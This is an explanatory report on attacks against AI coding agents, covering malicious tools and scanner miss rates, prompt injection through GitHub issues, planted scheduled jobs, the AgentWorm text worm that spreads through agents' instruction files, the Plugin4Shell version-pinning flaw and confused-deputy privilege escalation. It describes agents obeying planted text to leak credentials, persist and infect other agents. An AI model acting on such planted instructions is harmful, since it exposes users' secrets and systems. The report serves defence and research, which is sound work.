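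A common safeguard is a list of programs that the agent may run without approval. It doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker uses a program on the list and changes only its options. An operator therefore has to restrict the options too. The runtime could accept only a few approved options for each program. Many programs also accept a marker that ends the options, and they treat everything after it as data. Databases are protected in a similar way, by keeping commands separate from values. These restrictions work regardless of what the model has read.

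The threat model of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, lists tool argument injection separately from direct and indirect prompt injection. The distinction is useful because argument injection can occur without a model being involved. A researcher's post, *I reproduced a Claude Code RCE. The bug pattern is everywhere*, describes a case in the part of Claude Code that opens links. A user who clicked a malicious link would start Claude Code with settings the attacker had chosen, because the software treated text from the web as if the user had typed it. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.119 by changing how the software interprets the link.

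### Tools with malicious code inside

Liu and colleagues tested poisoned tools whose misleading descriptions caused harm only if the agent followed them. A tool can instead have an honest description and malicious code. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of attack, which succeeds if a user installs the tool and the agent selects it for a task.

A tool that runs on the user's machine can access the same files as the agent, including the agent's stored memory and credentials. It receives the user's request and the agent's earlier steps only if the agent includes them in the arguments. Some suppliers run tools on their own servers instead. These tools can misuse the data an agent sends them, and users can't inspect their code.

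Hu and colleagues sort 13 malicious behaviours by the three properties that security specialists usually try to protect: confidentiality (only authorised people can read data), integrity (nobody has tampered with data or code) and availability (the system keeps working).

| Property | Malicious behaviours |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Sending the tool's inputs to an attacker; saving them in a local file for later theft; sending local files to an attacker; searching for credentials; using stolen credentials |
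| Integrity | Adding false records to the agent's memory or knowledge base; deleting files; deleting database records; downloading an attacker's program |
| Availability | Occupying the main processor; occupying the graphics processor; delaying the tool's response; encrypting the agent's files |

The categories describe the first harmful act more than its consequences. For instance, using stolen credentials counts as a breach of confidentiality, but it can also exhaust a quota or run up a bill. A downloaded program counts as a breach of integrity even if it never runs. If it does run, it could carry out any of the other behaviours.

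To test whether scanners could recognise such tools, the researchers had language models write 100 for each behaviour, or 1,300 in total. They kept a tool only if it did the specified harm in an isolated test and was different enough in structure from earlier ones. They then inserted these malicious functions into 5,727 real tools from public registries to produce Trojans, which do their advertised job along with something harmful. All 130 Trojans they checked manually did both.

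The models' safety training didn't prevent any of this. The method produced working tools for every behaviour with GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, at an average cost of 1.3 to 3.3 US cents per tool. Since writing a malicious tool costs so little, an attacker's main difficulty is probably getting people to install it.

The researchers tested six scanners. VirusTotal combines the results of many antivirus programs, Bandit and Semgrep search for risky patterns in code, and the other three use language models to examine agents' tools. The table gives averages calculated from the paper's results for each behaviour and each type of benign tool.

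| Scanner | Missed, malicious code alone | Missed, Trojans | Benign repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| AntGroup MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| Flagged by any of the six | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Most scanners missed fewer Trojans than standalone malicious tools, even though a Trojan hides its harmful code among useful code. Hu and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the scanners often flag real tools even when they contain no malicious code. Bandit, for example, caught 86% of the Trojans but also flagged 63% of the benign repositories.

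The paper reports that the combined scanners were 81% accurate, but about 86% of the samples were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher. Hu and colleagues cite another study that found few malicious tools in real registries. If 10 tools in a registry of 10,000 were malicious, and the scanners' detection and false-positive rates stayed the same, they would catch about nine of the 10 and flag roughly 6,600 harmless tools. The researchers inspected 200 flagged tools from the benign set and found no explicit malicious behaviour in any.

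Results varied greatly between behaviours. Cisco's scanner missed only 1% of the standalone tools that used stolen credentials, but all of those that occupied a processor. Some of these failures stem as much from the test as from the scanner. A tool counted as hijacking the main processor if it kept usage above 90% for more than five seconds, which a legitimate data analysis might also do. Tools that saved their inputs for later theft wrote them to a local file, as many programs do when logging.

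Code alone often can't settle such cases, so Hu and colleagues propose checking whether a tool's code matches its description. Deleting files is suspicious in a currency converter but expected in a disk-cleaning tool. This check should catch some Trojans, but the attacker also writes the description and could make it broad enough to cover the harmful behaviour.

### Attacks on real users, and which flaws vendors have fixed

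Almost all of this evidence comes from laboratories. The 0DIN researchers attacked their own machine, the AI Now Institute published a proof of concept, and Hu and colleagues used synthetic data and local servers. Public records can make such demonstrations look like real attacks. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and its entry on the 0DIN demonstration, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), has a headline about compromised developer machines. Counting such entries as attacks would overstate how many users have been attacked.

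Attackers plant malicious code in software that developers trust. Zhu and colleagues cite the 2026 compromise of axios, a widely used JavaScript package, and The Hacker News mentions a compromise of PyTorch Lightning, a machine learning library. These attacks threaten anyone who installs the software, with or without an agent. There is less evidence about agents specifically, but RyotaK (2026) reports in *Poisoning Claude Code* that attackers had already exploited variants of the weaknesses he found in Claude Code's automated GitHub workflows, which a stranger can trigger by filing a bug report.

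In 2025 the security blog Embrace The Red showed in *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* that text on a web page could lead OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, to download and run malware. Vendors have responded unevenly to such findings. The same blog reported a weakness in the coding agent Devin to its developer, Cognition, in April 2025. According to *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Cognition acknowledged the report but hadn't answered questions about a fix more than 120 days later.

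Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released mitigations for several flaws in their agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, which covers findings that researchers presented at that year's Black Hat security conference. *Black Hat 2026* adds that organisations with similar default settings may still be at risk.

| Weakness | Vendor response |
|---|---|
| Malicious links that open Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.119 |
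| Malicious configuration files for Claude Code | Three patches in the six months before July 2026 |
| Claude Code flaws presented at Black Hat | Several patches, with the public identifier CVE-2026-54316 |
| Gemini CLI flaw presented at Black Hat | Google gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed which material the agent trusts when it runs unattended |
| AI Now's finding in Claude Code and Codex | No patch reported in July 2026 |
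| 0DIN's attack through setup instructions | Hall and Engelbrecht mention no fix |

A company can fix a link handler or stop an agent from loading a stranger's configuration file, because the correct behaviour is clear. In the 0DIN attack, however, Claude Code did what its users want when it followed a project's setup steps and corrected an error. A patch that prevented this would also prevent much legitimate work. Even developers who install every update therefore need to limit what a program can reach after an agent starts it, for example with a sandbox.

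## Scheduled jobs, automatic triggers and plugin updates

A developer who starts a coding agent by hand may notice strange output and stop it. But many agents start automatically, on a schedule or after a new bug report or software update, and run with nobody watching. Since nobody can review risky tool calls as they come up, the operator has to block them or approve them in advance. Approval is tempting because an overnight job that stops to wait for an answer is of little use.

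Automated runs also repeat, so a planted instruction may work again every night, or succeed on a later run if it fails at first. Unattended agents often use a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person. OWASP warns that such accounts may lack the oversight that comes with a user's session. A service account's keys may also stay valid for months, long after a person would have logged out.

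### Timed jobs

A scheduler is a tool that starts a task at set times. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page where an attacker has planted text instructing the agent to check the page again every 30 minutes. If the agent is allowed to use the scheduler, it can create this job with a single tool call. The job keeps checking the page after the user gets the summary and closes the session, and the attacker can put new instructions there at any time.

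Even if the job never steals anything, the owner pays for each run. At an illustrative $0.40 per run, the cost depends on the schedule:

| Schedule | Runs in 30 days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 720 | $288 |
| Every 30 minutes | 1,440 | $576 |
| Every 5 minutes | 8,640 | $3,456 |

Each run looks cheap, so a per-run cost limit wouldn't catch the job. A cap on total spending would limit the loss but might also stop the owner's legitimate jobs, whereas an expiry date affects only the unwanted job. If the job that runs every 30 minutes expired after seven days, it would run 336 times and cost $134.40. Without an expiry date, it would cost about $7,000 a year.

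Removing the planted text from the web page doesn't remove the job. The owner has to find the job in the scheduler, where it may look like any other job the agent created for the user.

### Event triggers that a stranger can set off

This scheduled job is hypothetical, but researchers have attacked event triggers in working software. On GitHub, a project can define a workflow, a series of steps that runs automatically after an event, such as someone opening an issue (a bug report or request). Some projects use a coding agent in these workflows to find duplicate issues or review proposed changes. Anyone with an account can usually open an issue on a public project, so a stranger can write text that the agent will read and decide when it runs.

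The agent may post its reply below the issue, so an attacker can often see the result, reword the instructions and open another issue. For such an agent, a benchmark that allows 15 attempts reflects the risk better than an average over single attempts.

Novee Security presented attacks of this kind at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Its researchers examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex in workflows that the tools' vendors ran in their own GitHub repositories, according to eSecurity Planet. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* summarises the findings.

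Instructions hidden in an issue could make Claude Code run code on the machine running the workflow. This could expose access keys and let the attacker change the repository. Another flaw let an attacker steal data by encoding it in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. PointGuard AI's *GitHub Issues Turn AI Coding Agents Against CI/CD (CVE-2026-54316, CVE-2026-12537)* notes that the data left through a domain the agent was allowed to contact. A list of permitted sites gives little protection when the attacker can open an account on one of them.

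PointGuard AI reports that Gemini CLI ran code before its sandbox started, and that an attacker could read credentials belonging to the process that launched it. With Codex, an attacker could make one run create a file that influenced a second agent later in the workflow.

All three vendors have issued fixes, but SC Media reports that Novee has warned of similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Updating an agent doesn't necessarily correct a workflow that a project has already copied. Novee therefore advises companies to review their workflows and limit the permissions of their access tokens. PointGuard AI says that nobody had confirmed widespread exploitation when Novee disclosed its findings.

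Blocking unknown websites would not stop every attack of this type. VPN Central's *GitHub comments can hijack Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and Copilot* describes researcher Aonan Guan's technique, in which the agent puts stolen secrets in a GitHub comment or a code change. The attacker needs no server to receive them, because the agent normally posts comments on GitHub.

Attackers have also targeted these workflows outside the laboratory. Pillar Security's *hackerbot claw adversarial agent targets top github repos* describes a campaign carried out by an AI agent. In one project that used Claude Code to review proposed changes, the attacking agent replaced the project's file of instructions for AI agents with hostile instructions. Claude Code detected and refused them within 82 seconds. Pillar Security says that no other control in the campaign stopped an attack in progress. The result is encouraging,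 but a single refusal is weak evidence of how often the model would resist.

### Instructions left in files for a later run

Agents that need to remember things between runs save them in files. If an attacker gets an instruction into such a file, the agent may treat it as one of its own rules in a later run. By then, the context may no longer show who wrote it.

The Codex attack worked roughly this way, although the file only had to last until the second agent read it. An operator can prevent this by starting each run in a fresh folder and passing on only what the next run needs. A workflow that looks for duplicate issues might pass on only a list of issue numbers, which ordinary software can check.

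An agent that keeps its own configuration for months is harder to protect. OpenClaw, for example, loads files of standing instructions whenever a session starts. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) used these files to build a worm (a malicious program that copies itself from one system to the next) made mostly of text.

An infected agent persuades a second agent to add the worm's text to its own instruction file. When the second agent next starts, it reads the file and performs a harmful action. The file also contains an instruction to pass the text on when posting in a shared channel, where other agents may read it.

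The researchers tested three ways to spread the text and three harmful actions: collecting information about the machine, using up computing power and tokens, and fetching further orders from the attacker. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. The infected agent had up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each. A trial counted as a success only if the text was saved, the harmful action ran after a restart, and the agent passed the text on.

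| How the worm spread | Success across all models | Range between models |
|---|---|---|
| Web page with the worm's text | 51% | 37–73% |
| Malicious skill from OpenClaw's marketplace | 82% | 53–91% |
| Direct message asking the agent to copy the text | 55% | 31–96% |

The overall success rate was 63%, ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. The rate for malicious skills may be too high for real conditions. The researchers say they scripted parts of the experiment, including pre-installed skill packages, so the rate may leave out some cases in which an agent would have refused to install the skill.

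In a separate test, the text was still in the file after five restarts in all 90 infections. The researchers also measured how far the worm could spread through a chain of agents, up to five steps. It averaged 4.8 steps through skills, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Agents tended to paraphrase the direct messages until the instructions became vague. Both tests apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most vulnerable of the five models tested.

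### Why AgentWorm was not an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues infected the first agent themselves. They ran the agents on one physical machine and connected them through simulated channels on a private network. They acknowledge that a real worm would spread more slowly, because agents would also read other messages and people might notice a request to change a configuration file.

The paper's figures for a large outbreak come from a calculation that assumes 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, each in contact with five others per cycle. With MiniMax-M2.5, each infected agent would initially infect 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others per cycle. If operators cleaned up 5% of infected agents per cycle, the share infected would level off at 95% to 97%, depending on the language model. Cleaning up half per cycle would lower that to 37% to 58%.

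These results depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per cycle instead of five, and half the infected agents cleaned up each cycle, the projected outbreak dies out. The calculation also assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts and the same chance of infection, which is unlikely because real users have different settings.

The worm also worked on Hermes Agent, another agent framework, after the researchers adapted it. It succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill-based attack on OpenClaw with the same model. The gap of 34 percentage points suggests that design makes a considerable difference, although Zhang and colleagues call the infection rates comparable. Hermes scans skills before installing them and loads their full instructions only when it needs them. The researchers got past the scanner by expressing the harmful steps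 differently.

### Which defences stopped the worm

Written warnings helped only somewhat. The researchers tested three levels of security instructions, taken from OpenClaw's users, on four of the models. General advice to be careful reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and telling agents to treat outside content as data reduced it to 53%. Explicit rules against changing configuration files reduced it to 37%. The agent sometimes read both the rule and the worm's text in the same file and followed the worm's text, which gave more specific steps.

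OpenClaw's built-in controls work outside the model, and the researchers measured their effect on each stage of the attack.

| Control | Text saved | Harmful action ran | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Shell restricted or switched off | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting the shell stopped all three harmful actions, but most agents still became carriers because they could change their instruction files with a separate file-writing tool. An operator who checked only for harmful commands could conclude that the attack had failed while the agent was infecting others.

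The sandbox stopped the worm because changes to the instruction file stayed inside a temporary container and disappeared when the session ended. Legitimate changes would disappear too, so an operator who wants the agent to remember something needs an approved way to save it.

To find out how many people used these controls, the researchers collected OpenClaw configuration files from public GitHub repositories. None of the 82 files they could analyse enabled the sandbox, and only three restricted commands. But just 14 of the collected files came from active deployments, and people who publish their configurations may not be typical. Operators can also isolate an agent with software that doesn't appear in these files.

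Zhang and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw switch on the sandbox by default. They also propose separating shared-channel messages from trusted instructions in the model's context. For the skill marketplace, they recommend mandatory code analysis, limited permissions for each skill, and digital signatures that identify the publisher. They did not test these further proposals against the worm.

### Updates that arrive in the background

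An update can also put hostile instructions or code on a machine without the user doing anything. In an early example from 2025, an official release of the Amazon Q extension contained an attacker's prompt.

Checking that the downloaded extension matched the official release wouldn't have helped; someone had to spot the prompt before publication. The same is true when an attacker steals a publisher's credentials. Pillar Security reports that in the hackerbot-claw campaign, the attacker used stolen marketplace credentials to publish a malicious extension. It started whichever major coding agents it could, with as few restrictions as possible, and prompted them to collect the user's access keys.

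Some plugin marketplaces try to prevent unwanted changes by pinning a plugin, which means approving one exact version of it. The marketplace reviews a commit (a version of the code saved in Git, a widely used version-tracking system) and records its 40-character identifier, called a hash. If the plugin's owner later changes the code, users should still get the reviewed version.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw that let a plugin's owner get around version pinning. AIR, which sells security products for agent plugins and skills, found the flaw in four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent requested the pinned version but didn't check that it had received that version.

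Git also lets owners name branches, which are separate lines of development within a project. With Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could give a branch the same name as the approved hash and make that branch the default. When the agent requested the hash, Git supplied the branch's code instead. Gemini CLI fetched the correct version but then selected the code to install by a label that an attacker could also use as a branch name.

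*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pinned hash and stops if they differ.

The flaw also affected plugins that users had already installed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace approves a new version and changes the pinned hash, the agent fetches the code again. An attacker could then supply different code without the user clicking anything.

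### How exposed users were, and how vendors responded

Attackers could probably have reached fewer users than the millions of agents that AIR says the flaw left vulnerable. They had to control the repository of a plugin that the victim used or was about to install. For every agent except Gemini CLI, the repository also had to be on a service that allows branch names resembling hashes. Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow such names, but GitHub doesn't.

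AIR cites its own earlier research to support its claim that attackers could gain control of plugins. It says a malicious skill it built reached more than 26,000 agents, and that the hijacking of 925 skills already in use affected 134,000. These figures are from other attacks, so they don't measure Plugin4Shell's reach. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem, although the Amazon Q compromise had shown a year earlier that an attacker could reach users through an agent's official release.

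AIR informed the four vendors in June 2026. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' public pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response | Public record on 27 September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June | Release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 | List of changes includes the missing check |
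| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No sign of a fix in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring it and will not fix it | Google had moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

OpenAI's next release, 0.147.0, also strengthened the isolation of plugins. A company that reads release notes to decide which updates are urgent could easily have missed Anthropic's fix, because the notes gave no reason to install it. Digital Matters found no security advisory from any of the four vendors and no public identifier for the flaw. Security teams often use such identifiers to check whether their software is affected.

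GitHub says its platform already blocks branch names that imitate hashes, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Both statements are true, so a company that uses Copilot can reduce its exposure by allowing plugins only from GitHub. The same restriction would not protect Gemini CLI's remaining users, who need to switch to another agent.

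### An owner, an expiry date, a record and verified code

Scheduled jobs, automatic triggers and plugin updates can all continue after the person who set them up has stopped paying attention. To keep control, an operator needs to know who is responsible for each one, when it ends, where it came from and what code it runs.

| Automation | Owner | Expiry date | Record of origin | Code to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
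| Timed job | Whoever pays for it and can cancel it | Date on which the job stops unless renewed | Session and request that created it | Any script the job starts |
| Event trigger | Maintainer of the workflow | Date on which the workflow stops unless renewed | Author of the workflow and of the event that started each run | Workflow file and agent version |
| Saved instructions | Operator of the agent | End of the run, unless someone approves keeping them | Run that wrote them and content it had read | Instruction file, compared with an approved copy |
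| Plugin update | Whoever approved the plugin | Date on which approval lapses | Publisher and exact version | Installed code, compared with the reviewed version |

The owner of a scheduled job should be a named person rather than a service account, because someone has to notice when the job becomes pointless. That person also needs permission to stop it. If the owner leaves the organization, someone else has to take over their scheduled jobs, or the scheduler should stop those jobs.

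An expiry date limits a job only if the agent can't extend it. Otherwise, an attacker could use the same planted text to make the agent create the job and renew it. The runtime can require a person to approve renewals, which takes little time if most jobs run for weeks before they expire.

For each scheduled job, the runtime should record the account that created it, the session, and the pages the agent had read before creating it. When planted text leads an agent to schedule a job, the account may belong to a user who asked only for a harmless summary. With the session and page records, an investigator can trace the job to the planted text and look for other jobs from the same source.

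Every plugin download, including background updates, has to be verified before any of the new code runs. Verification can confirm that a plugin is the version someone reviewed, but not that the review was thorough. A reviewed plugin can also download more code while it runs, as the setup script in 0DIN's demonstration did, and the plugin's pin doesn't cover that code.

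## How an attacker gains privileges through an agent

An attacker who can't get malicious code onto a machine may still be able to use an agent's existing access. If the agent serves people with different rights, the attacker may only have to ask the agent to use that access for them.

### The database agent as a confused deputy

Suppose a company has an agent that answers staff questions about the personnel database. Maria, an employee, is allowed to read only her own record, but the agent's account can read every record because the agent serves everyone. If Maria asks for a colleague's salary and the agent looks it up, the agent has become a confused deputy.

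The problem is much older than language models. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler could write usage statistics to a protected directory, which also held the billing file. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file told the compiler to write its debugging output there, and the compiler overwrote the file.

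Under the formal condition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), a confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent is permitted to access that resource but the user is not.

In Maria's case, her identity disappears partway through the request.

| Step | Identity attached to the request |
|---|---|
| Maria signs in and asks her question | Maria |
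| The runtime adds the question to the context | Maria, in the runtime's session record |
| The model requests a database query | None: the tool call has only a name and arguments |
| The runtime sends the query with the agent's credentials | The agent |
| The database checks permissions and returns the record | The agent |

The mistake happens in the fourth step. The runtime's session data still shows that Maria is signed in, but the runtime sends the query under the agent's identity alone. The database then correctly confirms that the agent may read the record, without checking whether Maria may.

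To fix this, the runtime can pass Maria's identity along with the query, and the database can return only the rows she may read. If the database can't tell users apart, the runtime has to restrict the query before sending it. Either way, the identity must come from the sign-in session, because if the model supplied it as an argument, Maria could claim to be the head of human resources.

Telling the model to keep salaries confidential is a weaker defence, because the colleague's record would already be in its context. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also notes that developers generally don't train models to question a user's authority.

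### What agent frameworks check by default

Many developers build agents with frameworks, which are libraries that run the loop of model and tools. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a tool call are authorised.

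In a demonstration with a simulated payment system, LangChain executed a tool call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. Mellafe Zuvic's own control, ScopeGate, rejected the same call because the account wasn't on the operator's approved list. The operator has to keep that list where the model can't change it, or planted text could make the model add the attacker's account.

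ScopeGate also blocked all 48 calls in a set of attempted bypasses. An earlier version had let through one call whose amount was "not a number", a special value that computers use for undefined results. That version rejected amounts above a limit, but computers never treat this value as greater than any number. The corrected version accepts only ordinary numbers within the permitted range.

Developers can add such checks to any of the three frameworks, so the audit doesn't show how many working agents lack them. But a developer who assumes the framework handles authorisation may never add any.

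### Four sources of excess privilege

**Inherited user sessions.** The easiest way to connect an agent to a service is often to let it use the user's own credentials. This gives the user no new access, but an attacker who plants text in the user's email could use all the access the user already has. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of an older type of GitHub access token. With broad repository access, the token lets an agent use about 40 tools in every repository the user can reach, even if the user only wanted a summary of one bug report. Of those tools, 16 can make changes.

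Saved approvals can widen access in the same way. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user permanently approves a file search tool while working in a sales folder. The tool can later search the user's home directory without asking again.

An agent that uses one service account for all its users needs enough access for every task any of them might request. This access tends to grow. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that new features bring new permissions, which remain after developers abandon the features.

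An attacker who steals the credentials for an agent's account can use its access without going through the model. In one OWASP scenario, the attacker finds an agent's long-lived access key in misconfigured cloud storage and uses it across several company services. Training the model to resist planted instructions wouldn't stop this attack, which continues until someone revokes or replaces the key.

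OWASP also describes an attacker who persuades an agent to obtain temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, then exploits a configuration error to keep them. Even without such an error, rights can last much longer than the work. If a repair takes ten minutes and the rights last 24 hours, the agent's calls would keep passing permission checks for the rest of the day, after it no longer needs the rights. *CreepScope* (2026) therefore distinguishes between authorising each call and maintaining least privilege over an agent's whole period of access.

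A shorter expiry time helps, but Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a credential can expire halfway through a task. Having the runtime withdraw the rights as soon as the task ends is safer, with the expiry time as a backup. Services also have to enforce the withdrawal. If a service checks permissions only when a job starts, a long job can continue after the operator has revoked its access.

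**Delegation between agents.** When an agent passes part of a task to another agent, it may not pass on the limits on that task. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains planted text requesting a payment. The agent hands this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid payment credentials, so the payment service accepts its call.

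OWASP describes a variant in which an attacker sends a request back and forth between two agents until one treats the request as already validated by the other and grants it. A delegated agent may also keep running, and keep its access, after the operator shuts down the agent that started it.

The usual remedy is for each agent to pass on only part of its own rights. The first agent could give the finance agent a credential that only lets it read those invoices. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds that each step should be cryptographically traceable to a human's permission, so a service can verify who granted the access.

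Narrowing rights at each step can stop agents from gaining extra authority or sending data to unapproved outside destinations. But *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a permitted destination that outsiders can see, such as the public GitHub comment in Guan's attack.

### Two rules for effective access

The four routes differ, but in each case the damage depends on how the system works out what a call may do. In a badly designed system, an attacker who controls the agent can use every permission of every tool:

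Effective access = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ P₃

Here P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the permissions of three tools, and the symbol ∪ means the union of these sets. In a well-designed system, a call may do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

Effective access = U ∩ A ∩ T

U is the user's rights, A is the agent's rights, T is what the task needs, and ∩ means intersection. Suppose Maria asks the personnel agent to email her how many leave days she has left.

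| Tool | Tool's credentials allow | Maria may | The agent may | The task needs | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel records | Read and change all records | Read her own record | Read all records | Read her leave balance | Read her leave balance |
| Payroll | Read all payslips and change all bank details | Read her payslips and change her bank details | Read all payslips | Nothing | Nothing |
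| Email | Send to any address | Send to any address | Send to staff addresses | Send one message to Maria | Send one message to Maria |

Under the union rule, an attacker gets everything in the second column, including the ability to redirect everyone's salary and email the whole personnel database to an outside address. Under the intersection rule, the attacker could at most get Maria's leave balance sent to Maria.

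Each limit in the intersection blocks something the other two would allow. Maria may not access her colleagues' records. The agent may not change her bank details, although she may change them herself. The task doesn't require her payslips, so the agent can't read them while doing it. Without that last limit, planted text could make the agent send Maria's payslips to a colleague, since both she and the agent are allowed to read them and email staff.

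The intersection rule can also block legitimate requests. Maria may want her department's average salary, which the agent can't calculate using only her rights. The operator could give her access to a separate tool that returns only the average. But if Maria requests the average before and after a new colleague joins, and nothing else changes, she can work out the newcomer's salary from the two figures and the size of the department. Surapani and colleagues identify such combinations of individually permitted requests as one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

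### Goel's analysis of cloud-hosted agents

Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, argues that many risks to agents in the cloud come from excessive privileges rather than new kinds of vulnerability. Goel is particularly concerned with ambient authority, the access a program gets automatically from the environment it runs in. For instance, a cloud container may hold access keys that any program inside it can read.

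His analysis describes three scenarios. In the first, a coding agent needs a shell to run tests, and instructions planted in a project's documentation lead it to run commands that send the container's access keys to an attacker. In the second, an agent runs in a restricted container but can start the company's automated deployment process, which has production credentials. The agent can therefore cause changes that it couldn't make directly. In the third, which is close to Maria's case, a company-wide agent retrieves source code for employees who have no access to it.

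Goel also ran a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1. Its five tools could read files, write files, run shell commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. He tested four risks, each with ten runs before adding a defence and ten after. A run counted as unsafe if the agent went beyond the task, for example by accessing a secret or using a privileged tool unnecessarily.

| Risk | Defence | Unsafe runs, before → after | Tasks completed, before → after |
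|---|---|---|---|
| Using the shell when file tools are enough | List of permitted tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 |
| Following instructions planted in a repository | Content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 |
| Reading secrets from the environment | Removing the secrets | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |
| Running a pipeline script that leaks secrets | Policy check | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 |

### How far 80 runs support the claim

With only ten runs per condition, the measured rates are rough. When all ten runs are unsafe, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to about 69%. The drops from ten unsafe runs to zero are too large to be plausibly due to chance, but the other two drops are less certain. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, a difference at least as extreme as four against zero would occur about 9% of the time if the defence had no effect, and one at least as extreme as nine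 against five about 14% of the time.

The clearest and least surprising results show that an agent can't read a secret from its environment after someone removes the secret. These results support Goel's advice to remove unneeded credentials, but they provide little evidence of how often real agents have them.

More runs wouldn't settle the broader claim either. Goel chose four risks that require no software flaw, so the experiment couldn't compare excessive privileges with vulnerabilities as causes of harm. His scenarios are enough to defend the word "many", but a claim about "most" risks would require a representative set of incidents and a judgment about whether narrower permissions would have prevented each one. The cases in earlier sections include examples of both causes, since the 0DIN attack used ordinary setup steps but Plugin4Shell depended on a missing version check.

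*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a separate study that tested 11 agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less powerful one would do. Goel's agent made the same kind of mistake in four of ten runs.

In *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, Hagverdiyev (2026) isolated the effect of permissions more directly. He exposed five small language models to planted instructions in 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each time a model requested an action, he saved the request and replayed it unchanged under broad and narrow credentials, so that only the permissions differed.

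The models requested 2,054 actions outside their tasks. With broad credentials, 1,649 of these succeeded, and harmful requests made up 8.9% to 37.8% of all valid requests, depending on the model. With narrow credentials, none succeeded. This is close to what the experiment's design would lead one to expect, because Hagverdiyev specified the correct permissions for each task in advance. Still, the experiment demonstrates that permissions can determine whether a manipulated model causes harm, even when they don't make the model harder to manipulate. It does not show whether anyone can specify those permissions correctly for ordinary work.

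### Do narrow permissions make agents less useful?

People use agents partly because they don't want to plan every step. A coding agent may turn out to need another repository halfway through a task. If its permissions are too narrow, it fails or has to ask for access. Frequent requests annoy users, who may respond by permanently approving everything, which again leaves the agent with overly broad permissions.

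The standard defense is for the operator to issue short-lived access for each task. The agent starts with an identity that proves which program it is but grants almost no access. When it requests an action, a separate service checks the user, the task and the proposed call. If they match, the service issues a credential for that action or task that expires soon afterwards. If the agent needs something else later, it makes another request.

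Checking permissions seems to add little delay. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, a typical request took about 2 milliseconds with either a broad credential or one limited to particular actions and resources. Using a separate policy program to check requests raised this to between 14 and 24 milliseconds, depending on the model. Those delays are short compared with the seconds a language model often takes to respond, though the measurements exclude the time to issue credentials.

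Misjudging which permissions a task needs is a larger problem. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that combines limits for each department with a small language model that predicts a task's permissions from its description. Noyan used 600 synthetic requests to an invented company and reserved 100 of them for testing. The system had 15 possible permissions, weighted from one to three by risk.

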